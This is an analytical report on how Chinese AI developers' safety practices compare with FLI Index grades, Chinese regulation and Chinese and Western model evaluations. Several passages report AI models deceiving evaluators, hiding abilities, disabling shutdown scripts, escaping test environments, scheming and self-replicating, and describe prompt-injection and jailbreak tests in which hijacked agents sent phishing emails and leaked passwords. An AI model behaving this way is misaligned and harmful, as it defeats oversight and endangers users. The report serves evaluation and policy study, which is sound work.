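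The objection is right about the standard's first priority, but it describes only some of the risks listed. Eight of the 31 risks fall under core socialist values, and these include terrorism, violence and pornography, which Western companies also try to block. Most of the other 23, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, could also appear in a Western policy. An assessor therefore has to credit the training that makes users safer, such as teaching a model to protect personal data, but not the training that protects the government and misleads users, such as teaching it to deny that Taiwan democratised.

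Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 pledge contributed to these standards. The China Media Project infers that "safety" in the pledge probably has the same political meaning. That inference seems too strong, since a company can help write a censorship test and also worry about hackers. But the overlap is a good reason not to treat the word "safety" in a Chinese document as evidence of work on frontier risk.

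None of FLI's 37 indicators directly concerns political censorship, so the Chinese companies lose little or nothing in the FLI Index for a practice that many Western readers would consider harmful. In this respect, the mismatch in norms probably helps their grades.

### Which graded indicators the law covers

| Safety task | Chinese rule | FLI indicator | Credit the rule justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
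| Labelling AI content | Binding | Watermarking | Most of it |
| Protecting users' data | Binding | User privacy | Some, depending on the company's record |
| Reporting incidents | Binding for serious cybersecurity incidents and illegal output | Serious incident reporting | A good deal, but not for dangers found in testing |
| Refusing harmful requests | Needed in practice for registration | Benchmark suites | No extra credit, because the benchmarks measure the result |
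| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Guidance only | Dangerous capability evaluations | None without evidence of tests |
| Setting limits for severe risks | Guidance only | Safety Frameworks domain | None without a company policy |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Proposed in a scholars' draft law | Three governance indicators | None yet |

Chinese companies have the clearest case for credit on labelling. The rules require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, so a separate company policy would add little.

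The case for giving credit on incident reporting is mixed. FLI's indicator covers both a company's public commitments to report serious incidents and its record of doing so. China's legal duty to report is a better guarantee than a commitment, but it is aimed at events such as hacks, data leaks and outages. It is unclear whether a developer would have to tell anyone if it discovered in testing that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, because no network would have been damaged.

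Professor Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI governance institute at a Chinese law university, has described the same gap. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with her, Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report to the government in time. Her account weighs heavily against the claim that the law makes company policies on frontier risk unnecessary, because she works within the Chinese system and isn't judging it by foreign criteria.

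Whistleblowing is another gap. AI Safety in China reported in 2025 that an expert group's updated draft AI law added protection for whistleblowers. The draft has no legal force, so Z.ai and DeepSeek can't cite it to explain why outsiders find no reporting channel.

Chinese law sets stricter requirements on some harms than FLI's indicators do. A regulation finalised in 2026 bans virtual-partner services for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14 to use emotional AI companions, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. FLI records lawsuits over chatbots and young people's suicides under safety incidents, but has no separate indicator for protecting children. A company that prevents such harm by following the regulation therefore earns credit only indirectly, through fewer recorded incidents.

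### Official guidance on frontier risk

FLI told its reviewers in June 2026 that no binding national regulation or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. Local rules don't fill the gap. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI applications, but it doesn't specify the risks, and none of the three companies' models falls under its rules. A draft standard in Shanghai lists the ability to help make biological weapons, deceive people and self-replicate among possible dangers, but requires evaluation only for cyberattacks.

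The government has instead addressed frontier risk through guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC was in no hurry to make new binding law and kept its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks.

TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The new version introduced principles for grading risks (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*) and made preventing loss of control a governance principle (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). It also warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) singled out the framework's call for an AI safety assessment system, but cautioned that the science of measuring AI safety is immature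 everywhere.

According to FLI's summary, version 2.0 of the framework recommends that developers regularly test whether their models might pose a loss-of-control risk. A company that left frontier safety to the government would therefore run such tests. Yet FLI found no published results for the three companies' flagship models. Mismatched norms don't explain this gap very well, because Chinese guidance recommends the same kind of testing.

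Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about frontier risk:

- It warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities, refuse instructions and acquire access or resources without permission.
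- It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of others that broke out of test environments and into real systems.
- It warns that AI agents may start cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task.
- It asks whether AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can foresee or control.
- It acknowledges that users of open models can remove the safeguards, and that developers can't then repair every copy.

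The framework also calls AI innovation and development the "first priority". Its principle on loss of control seems to come from President Xi Jinping. In July 2026, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under control, in a speech quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American AI safety institute MIRI. Version 3.0 repeats that list almost word for word, which makes binding rules more likely but doesn't create any.

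Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory. Some English-language coverage gets this wrong. Mills, for example, writes that it "mandates" content and data controls. Wen added that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when they supervise companies, so it may affect conduct before it becomes law, as GB/T 45654-2025 already does. But regulators can enforce that standard by refusing to register providers that don't follow it, and no comparable procedure yet applies to tests for biological weapons or loss of control.

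The binding steps since version 2.0 mostly concern other dangers. Concordia AI found that the new AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law creates no obligations for developers. The rule on AI companions protects users, especially children. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), companies have had to register some technology transfers in advance since 16 October 2026, and the government has proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. These two measures govern who may receive Chinese technology and don't require a developer to find out whether its model is dangerous.

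### How FLI's reviewers treated compliance

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opens its grading sheets with a briefing on Chinese law for its reviewers. The briefing covers national laws and rules, local rules, recommended standards, drafts, and policy guidance, and explains what each means for companies and how the authorities enforce it. Each domain then has its own summary of the relevant Chinese rules. FLI says it wants reviewers to judge Chinese companies within their own regulatory environment instead of relying on American and European assumptions.

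This is a serious attempt at fairness, and it makes ignorance of Chinese law a weak explanation for the low grades. But the risk-assessment summary still refers to DeepSeek's R1, although the reviewers were grading V4, and version 3.0 came too late to include. More importantly, FLI leaves reviewers to decide how much credit a legal duty deserves, so they could disagree about whether mandatory labelling earns any.

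FLI concludes that the three companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, not their own safety leadership. It adds that leaving the existential risks of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity".

Measures that a company takes to comply with the law are still part of its safety practice. A label helps a reader to recognise a fake photograph whether the company added it by choice or to avoid a fine. FLI should also apply its criteria consistently, so if reviewers credit an American company for a risk report that California requires, they should credit a Chinese company for an incident report that Beijing requires. A legal duty may even be a better safeguard than a voluntary commitment, because a company can't drop it when a competitor pulls ahead.

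The reply works well for labelling and fairly well for incident reporting, but it can't answer the charge of passivity, which concerns existential safety. Chinese law requires almost nothing of companies in that area. Calling the passivity "complete" does go too far, at least for Z.ai and Alibaba. Z.ai told FLI that it had an unpublished plan for controlling advanced AI, and Alibaba published its account of the ROME agent's misbehaviour although no known rule required it to.

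### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for managing systemic risk, which fits the definition of a safety framework. FLI's July finding that the company had none is therefore out of date.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. As 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes it, DeepSeek places each new model in one of three tiers for every risk by comparing it with existing models:

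| Tier | The model's capability | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models that companies keep on their own servers | Further analysis against risk limits, strict safeguards and approval |
| L3 | At least equal to those frontier models | Open release only if tests show a sufficient margin below the risk limit |

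DeepSeek says it will test models intended for open release without the filters that protect its own service, which is the right test for downloadable weights. The open release of any L2 or L3 model needs approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people, drawn from management and from safety, legal, technical and other teams. DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with a release if the risk is unacceptable.

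One weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what other developers have already released. If a competitor publishes the weights of a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model could fall into L1 without being any safer. Some commitments by Western companies also depend on competitors' behaviour. The policy also mentions risk limits, but much depends on how precisely DeepSeek defines them. Nobody yet knows whether the committee would block a commercially important release.

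DeepSeek's policy is strong evidence against the idea that Chinese law makes such documents unnecessary, because DeepSeek wrote it under the same laws that apply to Z.ai and Alibaba. Regulation may even have encouraged it. The committee of at least seven members matches the minimum size in China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science and technology, and the four risks in the policy closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. DeepSeek may have been trying to satisfy regulators in both places.

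DeepSeek would probably get a higher Safety Frameworks grade if FLI graded it again, but its Risk Assessment grade should improve only once it publishes test results. Z.ai and Alibaba can still fairly claim credit for what Chinese law requires of them on labels, personal data and incidents, but they can no longer plausibly blame that law for not publishing a safety framework.

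## What Concordia AI and other Chinese assessors report

Chinese assessors have little reason to mark Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek down for ignoring foreign customs, so their findings are a useful check on the low Western grades. But none of the main Chinese assessments grades companies on governance as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) Index does. Chinese assessors mostly test models or describe the field as a whole, and some don't name the developers.

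### What the Chinese assessments cover

| Assessment | What it covers | What readers learn about a company |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* | Policy, research and industry practice | Description, without grades |
| Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform | Tests of models from 15 developers | Trends by model family |
| CAICT's model tests | Coding models, content safety and much else | Little, because most results are anonymous |
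| Shanghai AI Lab's technical reports | Tests for severe risks | Scores for each named model |

Concordia AI surveys the field and tests models. The latest edition of its survey came out in July 2026 with an interactive website, according to its newsletter, AI Safety in China. Concordia AI criticises Chinese institutions, though usually mildly. It called the companies' reports on their December 2024 commitments generic. Concordia AI also found it "surprising" that CAICT left chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks out of a 58-page safety report in November 2025, since CAICT's president had stressed them in public.

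In that report, CAICT observed that Chinese and foreign evaluations use similar methods, but that foreign ones tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese ones on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's January 2026 report on safety governance doesn't grade companies either.

China also has no close equivalent of CAISI. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently when the Carnegie Endowment looked at it in June 2025. Bodies such as CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI therefore do the testing, each with its own methods and its own policy on naming companies.

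### How Concordia AI's risk index works

Concordia AI launched its monitoring platform in late 2025 to track models from 15 developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each domain, a model gets a Capability Score for what it can do and a Safety Score for how it behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or answers honestly under pressure. Concordia AI combines the two scores into a Risk Index, which is highest for models that are capable and poorly safeguarded.

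Suppose two models have the same knowledge of dangerous biology, but the first refuses nearly all harmful requests and the second refuses only half. The second gets the higher Risk Index. A third model that also refuses only half but has much less knowledge gets a lower index than the second, because its answers would be less useful to an attacker. A company can therefore lower its model's index by training the model to refuse more harmful requests, even if it publishes nothing about the training. Publishing a safety framework would not change the index.

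The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. The highest Risk Index that any model had reached rose by 31% over the year for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The model families behaved quite differently:

- OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four domains.
- DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.
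- Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risk.
- xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss-of-control risk.

The fall in the index for DeepSeek and Qwen is some of the best evidence in these companies' favour. New models are usually more capable, which raises the index, so a fall most likely means the newer models had better safeguards. This would have added little to either company's score in FLI's Risk Assessment domain, where reviewers look for published tests. However, Concordia AI did not report a similar fall for loss of control.

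Safeguards were still poor across most of the industry. On a test of 31 ways to get around a model's refusals, 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100, and only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently. On SOSBench, a set of harmful requests in realistic scientific language, 15% of models refused more than 80% of the biological requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20% of them. Only four models scored above 80 for honesty.

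Concordia AI found that open-weight models, which include DeepSeek's and many of Alibaba's, generally differed little from other models but had notably worse safeguards in biology.

In May 2026, AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. DeepSeek and Qwen had already shown this pattern, improving only in the three misuse domains. Training a model to refuse questions about weapons is fairly straightforward, but it is less clear how to train one not to deceive its developer.

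Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Over the whole previous year, the indices had risen by only 17% to 50%. Some of the larger increase probably reflects real gains in capability, since Chinese and American models both became much better at hacking in 2026. But Concordia AI had also changed the platform, and new tests or a new way of calculating the index could have raised the numbers too, so it isn't safe to treat the 2025 and 2026 figures as one series. Both announcements concerned the field as a whole, so they don't show whether DeepSeek and Qwen kept the improvement they had made by late 2025.

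### CAICT's tests and the missing names

In July 2025, CAICT tested how 15 open-source models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) handled programming tasks. The testers looked for ordinary failures, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. They rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high.

Some of the models' safeguards were rather weak, despite an overall rating of "medium". Concordia AI reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts when they described what they wanted in words, and that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attempts to get around their safeguards. When testers supplied existing code and asked for a malicious rewrite, the models resisted 53.7% of the time.

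CAICT gives its ratings without naming the models, but two came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. If "controllable" is the best rating, as its place in the list suggests, only four models did better than medium, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high risk. The counts don't set a similar minimum for DeepSeek or Zhipu. DeepSeek's two models could be the two rated high risk or two of the four best. Zhipu's four could be the four best or include both high-risk models.

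A foreign assessor could thus learn from CAICT's evidence that the Chinese industry has a problem with coding models, but not whether to lower DeepSeek's or Zhipu's score for it. Nobody can compare the ratings with another tester's results for the same model, or see whether a company fixed the weakness in its next release. Customers also can't avoid the two high-risk models, which removes one of the main reasons for a company to improve.

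The same problem affects one of CAICT's most alarming findings, that a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output increased by 200% when testers tried to manipulate it. This means the rate tripled, but without the starting figure, readers can't tell whether it rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, which would call for very different responses. CAICT also doesn't identify the model.

CAICT may have little choice about this, because it relies on AIIA to get companies to take part, and some would presumably stay away if they expected public criticism. The arrangement does have benefits. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, found that CAICT's benchmark was clearly the most regularly updated of three Chinese safety evaluations. For its first round in 2026, CAICT invited companies to register models for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results.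 Certificates would at least link results to names. But companies will probably choose to register their safer models, so a list of certificates would reveal little about the others.

Where CAICT has named a model, the finding was more about content than weapons. In a joint test of DeepSeek's R1, CAICT and the payments company Ant Group found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". R1 shows users its reasoning, so checking only its final answers would miss this material. The finding is useful to a Chinese regulator but has little bearing on frontier risk.

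### The Shanghai AI Lab framework

Shanghai AI Lab's work is much closer to what Western assessors look for. According to the project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the framework the lab wrote with Concordia AI covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, with tests in seven areas from hacking to fraud by groups of AI agents. The project has also released software that runs more than 25 sets of safety tests, so a Chinese developer doesn't have to build all of its testing tools itself.

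A developer using the framework asks where someone might use the model, who or what poses the threat, and which of the model's abilities would make harm possible. In biology, for example, the threat might be a novice at home with basic equipment who wants to produce a known pathogen, and the critical ability might be explaining why an experiment failed.

The framework sets red lines, which mark outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. Developers may release a model in the green zone as usual if they keep monitoring it. If a model is in the yellow zone, they should strengthen its safeguards and control its deployment, and if it is in the red zone, they should suspend development or deployment. The yellow lines are fixed scores, unlike the shifting tiers in DeepSeek's policy.

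### The first technical report

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab applied these zones to 18 models. Two were from DeepSeek, six were from Alibaba, and the rest were from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. The lab did not include any Zhipu models.

The lab put no model in the red zone. It found that none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion, and a few reasoning models crossed it for self-replication and scheming. The lab could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

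The "no red" result is weaker than it sounds, because no test score could have put a model in the red zone for hacking. The lab says existing benchmarks are not comprehensive or realistic enough to measure that red line, and that cybersecurity professionals should help make the final judgement.

The yellow lines are easier to check because the lab gives a formula for most of them. Take dangerous biological knowledge, where a model's safety score is the average of four numbers. For DeepSeek's R1 (the version of May 2025), they are:

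- 13.7, because it answered 86.3% of questions on hazardous biology correctly and got the other 13.7% wrong;
- 11.6, because it judged the toxicity of proteins correctly 88.4% of the time;
- 84.5, the percentage of openly dangerous questions it refused;
- 50.4, the percentage of SOSBench's subtler biological requests it refused.

The average is 40.1, which puts R1 well into the yellow zone. The lab set the yellow line at 55, based on the 60.5% that human experts scored on the first test, an assumed expert score of 80% on the second, and a minimum refusal rate of 80% on the other two. A model that scores 90% on both knowledge tests has to refuse every harmful request to reach 55, so the line becomes harder to meet as models score higher on those tests.

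The same method gives the scores below. Lower scores mean more danger, and those in bold are on the wrong side of the line.

| Safety score | Yellow line | DeepSeek R1 | Alibaba Qwen3-32B | OpenAI o4-mini | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mistral Small 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CyBench) | 60 | 75.0 | 82.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 95.0 |
| Fixing biological experiments | 41.3 | 51.1 | 59.1 | 45.1 | 48.3 | 69.1 |
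| Dangerous biological knowledge | 55 | **40.1** | **21.2** | **49.0** | **52.9** | **34.4** |
| Dangerous chemical knowledge | 51.3 | **38.8** | **35.4** | **51.1** | **48.4** | **42.2** |

The lab tested some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, producing 21 sets of results. Only Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning and Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, clear the line for biological knowledge, and only Llama clears the line for chemistry. The Chinese models are further below both lines than the American ones in the table, but so is the European one.

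The gap comes mostly from refusals. R1 and o4-mini score about the same on knowledge of hazardous biology (86.3% and 87.7%), but o4-mini refused 74.8% of SOSBench's biological requests and R1 refused 50.4%. DeepSeek's V3 refused 12.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 95.6%. Nearly every model, Chinese or Western, refused few of the openly dangerous chemical questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B refused 1.3%, V3 3.3%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.4%.

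Reasoning seems to have affected Alibaba's and Anthropic's models in opposite ways. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B's refusals of openly dangerous biological questions fell from 79.1% to 35.7%, and its SOSBench result also got worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SOSBench refusals in biology rose from 67.9% to 95.6%. This is probably because Anthropic had trained its model to use the extra reasoning to recognise dangerous requests, while Alibaba had either not done this or not succeeded. If so, the results are evidence of weaker safety practice at Alibaba that no policy document would have revealed. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and both are now old.

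The American models were more worrying on practical laboratory work. When given protocols with deliberate mistakes, o4-mini found the critical error 45.1% of the time, compared with 38.4% for human experts and 20.9% for R1. However, R1 came close to the experts on a multiple-choice test of the same skill, scoring 76.9% to their 79.0%.

The lab acknowledges most of the limits of these tests. It didn't try hard to elicit the models' full abilities, so their true scores for dangerous capability may be higher. However, earlier studies found that models with high scores on hazardous knowledge gave people no significant advantage over using the internet. The lab also counts refusals the same way for every model, which overrates open-weight models, including Meta's and Mistral's.

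For hacking, the yellow line corresponds to solving 40% of the 40 professional-level challenges in CyBench. R1 did best in July 2025 with 25%. (The lab's conclusions mistakenly give 25% to V3 and 7.5% to R1, but its results table shows 10% for V3 and 25% for R1.) The lab added that it could not rule out that frontier models had already crossed the line. A few months later, the top CyBench score in Concordia AI's first monitoring report was 40%, right on the line.

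### The second technical report

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the lab's work in February with 13 newer models. Eight are Chinese, from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba, but none is from DeepSeek. The update covers hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It has no new tests in biology or chemistry, the areas in which DeepSeek and Alibaba had looked worst.

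The hacking test, PACEbench, now has 32 simulated settings. In 17 of them, a model attacks one machine with a known flaw. The others are harder because the model may have to find the vulnerable machines among safe ones, use one break-in to reach the next machine, or get past a firewall. The model gets five attempts at each challenge, and the harder settings make up 80% of the score.

| Model | Developer | PACEbench score |
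|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | ByteDance | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 0.063 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 0.012 |

In 2025 the lab proposed a score of 0.5 as the yellow line for this benchmark. All ten models score below it, but the lab has since added harder settings, which make the old line more difficult to reach. Grok 4's score looks too low for a model of its general ability. The model may have refused the tasks or had trouble with the tools, in which case the score doesn't measure how dangerous it could be.

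The report also contradicts itself on whether any model got past a firewall. Liu and colleagues write that none did, but their results table credits Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 with one of the three firewall challenges each, and the total scores include this credit. The lab had made a similar statement in the first report, so the text may be out of date. A reader who relied on the text would underestimate one Chinese model and two American ones.

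The GLM-4.7 result is a rare outside measurement of a dangerous capability in a Z.ai model. It is consistent with Z.ai telling FLI only that it had commissioned no independent testing before release. The result also can't supply the information missing from Z.ai's grade, because FLI assessed GLM-5 and the lab considered only models available by 31 January 2026.

The work on deception is more useful to developers than to graders. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas when 1% to 5% of its training data consisted of flawed examples. Removing some of those examples helped only a little. A company that wants an honest model therefore has to check its training data carefully, and outsiders can't tell whether it has done so from the model's score or from a promise to keep data secure.

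### Are Chinese assessors more lenient?

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI don't appear to be lenient towards Chinese models. The lab published refusal rates of 1.3% and 3.3% for models it named as Alibaba's and DeepSeek's, and Concordia AI found that GPT and Claude were the model families with consistently low risk. Both use many tests from Western researchers, and the lab ran several of its evaluations on software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Differences between Chinese and Western norms therefore explain little about the results on dangerous capabilities and refusals, because these Chinese assessors chose similar measures and also found the Chinese models' safeguards inadequate.

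They could still be lenient towards everyone. The lab judged hacking risks to be "within a manageable range", which was generous given that the models' successors reached the warning level within months. It was more careful about biology. It noted that OpenAI had rated its ChatGPT Agent a high biological and chemical risk and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and it took a similar precaution by refusing to rule out the yellow zone.

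CAICT is harder to judge. Its tests were demanding enough to show that amateurs could get working attack code from Chinese models about a third of the time, and it rated two of the 15 models "high". But it protects the companies by not naming them. Given the Chinese focus on domestic law and values, a good result from CAICT may also have little to do with frontier risk.

No Chinese assessor has published governance grades comparable to FLI's. None has publicly scored, for example, whether Z.ai protects whistleblowers or whether anyone at Alibaba could stop a release. The lack of scores doesn't mean that the assessors approve of the developers' governance. Concordia AI advises some of the developers it tests, and CAICT needs companies to keep volunteering, so neither has much to gain from publishing failures.

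The lab's framework provides a Chinese standard for judging the release of model weights, a decision that matters a great deal to DeepSeek and Alibaba. Under the framework, a developer should control the deployment of any model in the yellow zone. By the lab's formulas, R1 and all six Alibaba models it tested were in that zone for biological and chemical knowledge, yet their developers had already released the weights for anyone to download. The lab called its thresholds preliminary, and Meta and Mistral had also released models that crossed them. But a Chinese assessor applying the framework strictly would have had to criticise the DeepSeek and Alibaba releases, for much the same reasons as a Western assessor.

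## Comparing Western tests of the same models

Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, so test results can help show whether a developer's safety practice is weak or the evidence for it is missing. If DeepSeek does careful safety work that it never writes up, its models should hold up reasonably well when outsiders attack them. If they don't, the problem is not only missing evidence. CAISI, an American government centre, has published the most detailed Western tests of this kind, and its results for one DeepSeek model can be compared directly with Shanghai AI Lab's.

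### What CAISI tested

CAISI evaluates Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to. Five of its evaluations differ a good deal in what they cover:

| Published | Chinese models | American models compared | Safeguards tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Yes, and censorship |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | No, only censorship |
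| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | No |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Yes |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading models, unnamed | Only during hacking tests |

The September 2025 evaluation used 19 benchmarks and reported the worst results on safeguards. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models as agents in a simulated office where it had planted malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow those instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also complied with nearly all openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with few.

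GLM-5.2 did much better ten months later. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. Public jailbreaks often made its answers to malicious questions less detailed.

GLM-5.2 did worse in biology. It answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American models. The other Chinese models included DeepSeek V4, whose own evaluation two months earlier had covered only capability and cost. This comparison is therefore CAISI's best evidence about the safeguards of V4, the model that FLI graded, and it suggests that they were weaker than GLM-5.2's in biology.

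CAISI assessed Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In one test, a model has to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. On ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test, K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

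### Criticisms of the design

CAISI has a political reason to choose tests on which Chinese models do badly. Its announcement of the September 2025 results quoted Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Several of the most important tests are also private, so outsiders can't repeat them.

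Private tests have an advantage, however, because no developer can train for them. DeepSeek's report on V4 suggested the model was about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI put the gap at eight months, using some tests that had never been public. The centre says it chose its benchmarks in advance and didn't select them by result. It also found V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and its decision to publish that finding suggests it wasn't trying to discredit DeepSeek.

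The size and scope of the safeguard tests limit what the results can show, though this worries me less than you might expect given the politics.

The test of malicious hacking requests has only 30 questions. The biology test measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is right, so a model that gives a detailed but wrong answer counts as unsafe.

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) criticises the US government for measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones. He argues that a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if a better one exists. The Kimi K3 results illustrate his point. The model was well behind the American models on average, but it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, although the simulated network had no active defenders.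 Remler also complained in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments, all late. This has since improved, and the Kimi K3 results came out a week after the model.

### The benchmarks behind the Current Harms grades

The same companies look far better on the four benchmark suites that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave its reviewers. Alibaba's model led on HELM Safety and Z.ai's led on AIR-Bench, while DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched Google's model on AIR-Bench and TrustLLM. FLI called Alibaba's benchmark performance "stronger-than-expected" and listed it among the company's strengths.

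Unlike the other tests, AIR-Bench takes its categories from eight sets of Chinese, EU and US government rules and the policies of 16 companies. It sorts everything these documents prohibit or restrict into 314 narrow categories, with test requests for each. A high score therefore means that a model refuses what regulators and companies already forbid. This probably favours Chinese developers, who train their models for a similar test before registration.

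CAISI and Stanford can both be right. The suites measure the first line of defence, and CAISI's tests measure what happens when someone tries to get past it, as a person who wants to cause severe harm is likely to do.

### What can distort a comparison

CAISI has tested downloaded weights since its first evaluation, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). CAISI warns that tests of the developers' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards. The difference could be large for GLM-5.3. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), but only the training is certain to come with the downloaded weights.

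**Removable safeguards.** Testing an open model with its refusals in place favours the developer, because users can remove those safeguards. CAISI tested the models this way, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. Axios reported that Z.ai, when it announced GLM-5.3, conceded that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified the model. A closed American model and an open Chinese one with identical refusal rates would therefore not be equally safe.

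**Test settings.** Japan's AI Safety Institute ran into this problem in October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). On the 41 ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor. The testers found in the logs that the model had never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the tasks. After they changed three settings that control how the model's earlier reasoning is passed back to it, its score rose to 8.34, higher than the 5.22 they had recorded for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

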